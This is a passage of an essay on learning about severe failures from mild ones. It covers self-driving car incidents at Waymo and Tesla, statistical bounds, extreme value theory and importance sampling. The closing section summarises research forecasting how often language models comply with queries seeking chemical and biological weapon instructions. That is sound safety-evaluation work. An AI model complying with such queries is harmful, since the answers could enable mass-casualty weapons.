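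This is the best case here for learning about severe failures from mild ones, because the same kind of harmless event kept happening where harm was possible. However, 12 of the 13 events in the July filing happened on two days, presumably because one closed road can cause the same mistake in every Waymo car that reaches it. Those 12 provide much less information than 12 unrelated mistakes would.

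### Glare, fog and dust

Tesla's case is the only one of the eight in which perception was clearly the main fault, and the only one with a death. Its Full Self-Driving system relies on cameras alone and requires a driver to supervise it. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counted nine such crashes by March 2026.

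In these crashes, the cameras' view got worse, and the software did not detect this or warn the driver until just before the impact. In the crashes identified through Tesla's answers, the system had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has since developed an update to the part that detects poor visibility, but by its own analysis the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes.

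The agency calls glare, fog and dust relatively common, but a lower error rate in clear weather might not have prevented the crashes. In the Virginia test-track experiment, the detector with the longest range on a clear day had the shortest range on a rainy night. Fewer errors in glare and fog probably would have helped, and a company can measure the error rate in those conditions before it sells a car.

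It is unclear whether milder failures came first. The fatal crash happened in November 2023, and Tesla began work on the update in June 2024, the day after it reported the crash. NHTSA has asked about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of using only cameras, though the title alone proves little. Tesla told the agency that gaps in its data and labeling prevented it from identifying all such crashes uniformly, so there may have been more than nine.

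### Do minor and serious crashes fall together?

In Waymo's own comparison with human drivers, serious-injury crashes fall along with injury crashes overall. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that, by the company's figures, its cars have 80% fewer crashes with injuries and 91% fewer with serious injuries. If human drivers had 1,000 injury crashes over some distance, 50 of them serious, Waymo's cars would have 200 over the same distance, four or five of them serious. The serious share would fall from 5% to about 2%.

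Other company figures are similar. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer cited 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, a reduction of 92%. By late 2026 the company put the reduction in serious crashes at 95%, according to Rivers. That may be an improvement on 91%, or Waymo may have counted different crashes.

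These numbers fit the view that severe errors are ordinary errors in worse circumstances. If serious crashes had separate causes that ordinary progress left untouched, we would expect them to fall less than minor ones, but they fell more. However, the numbers compare software with people, not with an earlier version of the software. People speed, drink and fall asleep at the wheel, which makes crashes worse. A car that never did so could have far fewer serious crashes than people even if its detector missed just as many pedestrians. A better test, for which only the companies have the data, would compare detection errors and crashes by severity across successive versions of one company's software on the same roads.

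Totals also don't show what caused the crashes. In the invented example, all four or five serious crashes could come from strange misperceptions that no human driver would have, and the total would still be 91% lower. Other crashes involve no misperception. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car struck a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Education Week reports that, according to Waymo, the car's software detected her as soon as she began to emerge. If so, a better detector would not have helped, though a lower speed might have.

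Crash totals also omit failures that happen to hurt nobody. The 12 school-bus citations and the 11 closed-lane incidents in the fall of 2026 do not count toward Waymo's crash rate, although a child or a road worker could have been in the way.

The published cases have the opposite bias, since a failure usually reaches the public because it caused a crash, broke a law in front of witnesses or led to a recall. Six of the eight cases here are Waymo's, but this doesn't mean that its software is worse than Tesla's, because Waymo's cars have no driver to step in, while a Tesla driver may prevent a crash that nobody then hears about. Faults in prediction and priorities outnumber faults in detection, which may also be an effect of the selection. A software recall needs a defect that engineers can describe and correct, and a slightly unreliable detector's scattered misses, which have no common pattern,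 would be much less likely to lead to a recall.

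## Estimating rare failures from frequent ones

Published crashes are too few and too unevenly reported to show how often a company's driving software makes a dangerous mistake. The company has far more data, but nearly all of it records safe driving, and the worst failures may not have happened yet. The company can still put an upper limit on how common those failures are, or try to forecast them from the milder failures it sees every day.

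### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a failure has probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. After n trials without a failure, one can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons. If a surgeon has done an operation 100 times without a certain complication, the risk could still be 3%.

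By the same rule, a detector that finds all 30 people lying in the road in a test could still miss up to 10% of such people. An average error rate gives an even looser limit for so small a group. The trials have to be independent, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback note in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, and 30 consecutive video frames of one person are close to a single trial.

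In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) worked out how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove that they are safe. Their benchmark was the 2013 US rate for human drivers, 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

| What the driving has to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed, deaths | Miles needed, injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
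| The true rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the smallest number of miles in the deaths column. Fleets have grown since then, and Waymo reported more than 200 million fully autonomous miles in 2026. But even if nobody had died in those miles, the upper limit on the death rate would be 1.5 per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate. That many miles are enough to estimate a fleet's injury rate fairly well, but not its death rate. The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate, while companies keep changing their software.

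In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list post, a researcher objects that this reasoning considers only a car's mileage and ignores other evidence, such as design reviews and earlier tests. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that their car's death rate is 0.1 per 100 million miles, and think that otherwise it is 10. After 50 million miles without a death, the probability they give the higher rate falls from 10% to 0.08%. If they had started at 50%, it would fall to 0.7%. The objection is fair, but the result then depends on the engineers' starting confidence, which they must justify with evidence other than those miles. The researcher agrees that strong claims remain hard to prove.

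### Extending the curve from near misses to crashes

Counting crashes ignores how close the other encounters came to being crashes. A common measure of closeness is time to collision, the time until two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. A car 20 meters behind another and closing at 10 meters per second has a time to collision of two seconds. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that hydrologists and insurers also use, turns such measurements into a crash forecast:

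1. Record the shortest time to collision in each encounter.
2. Keep only the encounters below a threshold of u seconds.
3. Fit a curve to how quickly these become rarer as the time approaches zero.
4. Extend the curve to zero, which is a crash.

The theory supplies the shape of the curve. For a wide range of distributions, values beyond a sufficiently extreme threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. The share of the selected encounters that end in a crash is then

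R = (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets how quickly the encounters become rarer, and ξ sets the shape of the tail. The tail is heavy if ξ is above zero and comes to an end if ξ is below zero. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−u/σ). Multiplying R by the yearly number of encounters below the threshold gives the expected number of crashes.

Small errors in ξ greatly change the predicted crash rate. With a threshold of 1.5 seconds and σ = 0.2, the formula gives about one crash in 270 selected encounters if ξ is 0.1, one in 1,800 if ξ is 0, and one in a million if ξ is −0.1.

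Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, compared such forecasts with crash records. They observed traffic for eight hours at each of 12 junctions with traffic lights and forecast the number of right-angle collisions. At seven of them, the forecast fell within the 95% confidence interval from the crash records. Their simulations suggested that three to six weeks of observation would give estimates about as precise as four years of crash counts.

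In a more recent check, *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) simulated five junctions in Leeds with a model trained on over 1,000 hours of real traffic. They ran five one-hour simulations of each junction and compared their crash forecasts with police records for 2021 to 2023. When they fitted a curve to each hour and averaged the results, the forecasts fell within the 95% intervals at all five junctions. Fitting one curve to all five hours together made the average error slightly smaller, but the forecasts then fell within the intervals at only three junctions.

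The five-out-of-five result is weaker than it sounds because the intervals are wide. A junction with one recorded crash a year had an interval from 0.21 to 2.92, and a guess of 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would also have fallen within all five intervals. The calculation also omits a factor. R is the chance of a crash in a single encounter below the threshold, but the published formula multiplies it by the number of observation periods in a year and not by the number of such encounters. Including that number would raise the forecasts, perhaps by a lot.

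Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017), in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, found that the method also gave reasonable forecasts from a 250,000 km field test of cars on the road, when compared with statistics on rear-end crashes. In his thesis, *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory* (2017), Åsljung reports that measuring closeness to the point where a collision becomes unavoidable worked better than measuring closeness to the collision itself. This work concerned human drivers, but Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026), in *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, have since applied the approach to field data from Volvo cars to estimate the average time between failures of automated driving and driver assistance systems.

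### When near misses and crashes have different causes

All these forecasts assume that near misses and crashes lie on one continuum. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) makes the assumption explicit by treating collisions as the most extreme conflicts. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) calls this requirement smoothness, meaning that the pattern in the observed data must continue beyond the observed range.

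Evidence from human drivers is mixed. In *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, Jonasson and Rootzen (2014) examined data from the 100-car study, which recorded people's everyday driving. They found a "severe discrepancy" between near misses and crashes with the vehicle ahead. Part of the discrepancy may come from how researchers select near misses, so it doesn't prove that near misses and crashes have different causes. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* gives more support to the idea that near misses and crashes lie on a continuum, but only for events of moderate and high severity. It leaves extreme crashes to future research.

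An invented example shows what happens to a forecast when the assumption is false. Suppose that a detector sometimes loses sight of a pedestrian for a moment, and that misses lasting at least t seconds occur

100 × 10^(−2t) times per 1,000 miles

This is the generalized Pareto curve with ξ = 0. Suppose also that only misses of three seconds or more cause crashes. The formula predicts one such miss per 10 million miles. But the software also has a separate fault, such as ignoring people who are lying down, that causes one such miss per million miles. The table shows what a 10,000-mile test drive would contain on average.

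| Length of miss | Ordinary misses | Misses from the separate fault |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5 seconds | 100 | 0.01 |
| At least 1 second | 10 | 0.01 |
| At least 1.5 seconds | 1 | 0.01 |
| At least 3 seconds | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The log has only about a 1% chance of containing the fault. Otherwise, the curve fits the data very well but forecasts one long miss per 10 million miles when the true rate is 11. By the rule of three, the company would have to drive 3 million miles to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

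If engineers then cut ordinary misses tenfold, the forecast falls from 1 to 0.1 long misses per 10 million miles, but the true rate falls only from 11 to 10.1, which is 101 times the new forecast. If the separate fault had been 100 times rarer, the true rate would have been only 10% above the original forecast. The method can therefore work well while ordinary errors cause most long misses, but become misleading as those errors decline.

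Cars' own records may make this worse, because a car that calculates time to collision from its own detections records no near miss with a person it failed to detect. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes estimates of crash risk in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles that combine extreme value theory with near misses from self-driving cars' perception data.

Some published safety models make the same assumption as the forecast in the example. *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) calculates the chance of a severe accident from how often a car overlooks hazards and for how long. In its model, a car that overlooks one hazard in 10,000 has nearly a 2% chance of such an accident in 9,100 hours of driving. The lengths of these lapses follow an exponential distribution, chosen partly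 for convenience. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that initially overlooked hazards may be a different category with a different distribution, but do not explore this.

### Making rare crashes common in a simulator

Instead of extrapolating to rare crashes, testers can make them happen more often in a simulator and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. If p(x) is the real probability of a situation x and q(x) is its probability in the simulator, each simulated crash counts as p(x)/q(x) of a crash:

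estimated crash rate = (1/N) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over the runs that end in a crash

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the car on one trip in a million, and the car hits them 20% of the time. The true rate is one crash in 5 million trips. If the simulator makes a pedestrian step out on one trip in ten, 1,000 simulated trips produce about 20 crashes. Each counts as 0.000001/0.1, or 0.00001 of a crash, so the total is about 0.0002 crashes in 1,000 trips, which is the correct rate of one in 5 million. Ordinary simulation would need about 100 million trips to produce as many crashes.

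The method is much harder to apply to real traffic, where many road users' actions all vary. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, warn that the variance of the estimate can grow exponentially with the number of variables. The weight of a run is a product of one ratio per variable, so a few runs can have enormous weights. If each variable multiplies the average squared weight by 1.5, 50 variables multiply it by about 600 million. Most tests of this kind had therefore covered only simple scenarios.

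Liu and Feng propose training the simulated traffic to create dangerous situations that are also likely on real roads. Feng and colleagues developed this idea in 2023 by training simulated drivers only on safety-critical moments. These drivers behave normally most of the time and act dangerously at chosen moments. This changes far fewer variables and keeps the importance weights manageable.

Both methods find only the crashes that the simulator can produce. In a simulator such as nuPlan, which gives the planner the true positions of road users, the estimate omits every crash caused by failing to detect a pedestrian. Calculating the weights also requires the real frequency p(x). If pedestrians step out ten times as often as the tester believes, the estimated rate will be ten times too low.

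Even realistic simulated traffic can have the wrong number of crashes. In the Leeds experiment, Liu and colleagues also counted crashes in the simulator itself. They found none at three junctions, but 1,752 and 47,304 a year at the other two, where the real figures were 0.67 and 2.67. Only the model's near misses were useful, probably because it had learned from many near misses but few or no crashes.

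### Why more driving may not remove rare failures

Rare events are hard to learn from as well as hard to count, a problem Liu and Feng call the curse of rarity. A network learns by estimating from data which change to its weights would reduce its errors. If only one sample in a million is relevant to safety, the other 999,999 add noise to that estimate. Liu and Feng prove that, under a simplifying assumption about the size of this noise, discarding the irrelevant samples would reduce the estimate's variance at least a millionfold. But it is difficult to identify the relevant samples. Crashes alone are not enough, because the network also needs to learn from dangerous situations that it handled well.

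*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, a 2018 post by Koopman, argues that fixing every observed failure might not make a car safe enough. Two hypothetical cars both fail once per 1,000 miles. The first has 1,000 kinds of failure, each occurring once per million miles. The second has 10 million kinds, each occurring once per 10 billion miles. Engineers fix each kind of failure completely the first time they see it. After 5 million miles, the first car fails only once per 148,000 miles. The second car still fails about once per 1,000 miles, because the roughly 5,000 kinds of failure engineers have fixed are only 0.05% of the total.

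A company cannot tell the two cars apart by their initial failure rate, but it can check whether failures repeat. If nearly every failure is of a new kind, fixing them one at a time will not help much. Koopman concludes that cars need to recognize unfamiliar situations and stay safe in them. His short post does not settle the empirical question of how closely real driving resembles the second car's case.

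Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, offer a mathematical model of slow learning. In their model, 90% of the training examples are of one common type with two equally correct answers, as when a driver could pass an obstacle on either side. The data show only one answer each time, so these examples keep pushing the network's weights in random directions. Each rare example has a single correct answer. After T training steps, a case with probability p has pushed the weights in the right direction by an amount proportional to pT, while the random pushes have grown in proportion to √(T/d), where d is the dimension of the input. The useful part stands out only when

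T ≥ about 1 / (d·p²)

A case that is ten times rarer therefore takes 100 times as many steps to learn, although collecting the same number of examples of it would take only ten times as much data. The problem is worse when many rare cases matter together. Halving the combined probability of the cases the network has not yet learned takes 16 times as many steps for a moderately heavy tail and 1,024 times as many for a heavier one.

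The model has only one hidden layer, and its result depends on the common examples having ambiguous answers. This condition fits networks that imitate human driving better than pedestrian detectors, since whether an object is a person usually has only one right answer. The paper lists training on detection and tracking among the ways to reduce the noise.

They also have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Both write for Mobileye, which develops driving systems, and their companion post, *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), promotes Meteor, a Mobileye tool for finding rare failures. The post's main example is a fallen motorcyclist in the road, which is too rare to affect average scores much. Meteor examines a network's failures, describes a possible cause in words, and finds or generates similar scenes to check whether the failure recurs. The network then trains on the worst confirmed type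 of scene.

This resembles group DRO, but it searches for the groups automatically, so no one has to list them in advance. The search begins with failures in the training data, so it has no starting point for kinds of scenes that are absent from those data. The post gives no figures for how much Meteor reduces errors.

### Forecasting rare behavior in language models

Developers of language models have a similar problem, since they may test a model on a few thousand queries before users send it billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, adapted extreme value theory to this case. Their equivalent of a near miss is a query with a small chance of producing a harmful answer. A model may refuse such a query 999 times and comply once, so a single refusal is little evidence that the query is safe. The researchers measured this chance, which they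 call the elicitation probability, and extrapolated from the queries where it was highest.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. The method assumes that, for large n,

−ln Q(n) = C · n^(−k)

and estimates C and k from the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose that one query in 100 has a probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. Then −ln Q falls from 9.2 to 6.9, or by a quarter, for each tenfold increase in n. Continuing the pattern gives about 0.6% for one query in 10,000 and 2% for one in 100,000.

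Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, with queries seeking instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and underestimating is the more dangerous kind of error.

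They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary queries determine its forecast. The simpler method's forecasts were too low 72% of the time. The difference in accuracy was larger when they forecast how often a query's probability would exceed a high level that no test query had reached. There, the tail method was off by a factor of about 6 to 7 on average, and the simpler one by 2,000 or more. So even without distribution shift, typical behavior was a poor guide to rare behavior, and the worst observed cases were a much better one.

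A driving company could try something similar by treating a pedestrian detected with low confidence as a near miss. The method would still not reveal a separate fault that did not appear in the ten worst cases.

The forecasts also depend on test queries and later queries coming from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues drew both from one large collection and did not test the forecasts under a distribution shift. Real attackers change their queries when the first ones fail, and customers find new uses for a model. The largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would be a millionfold.
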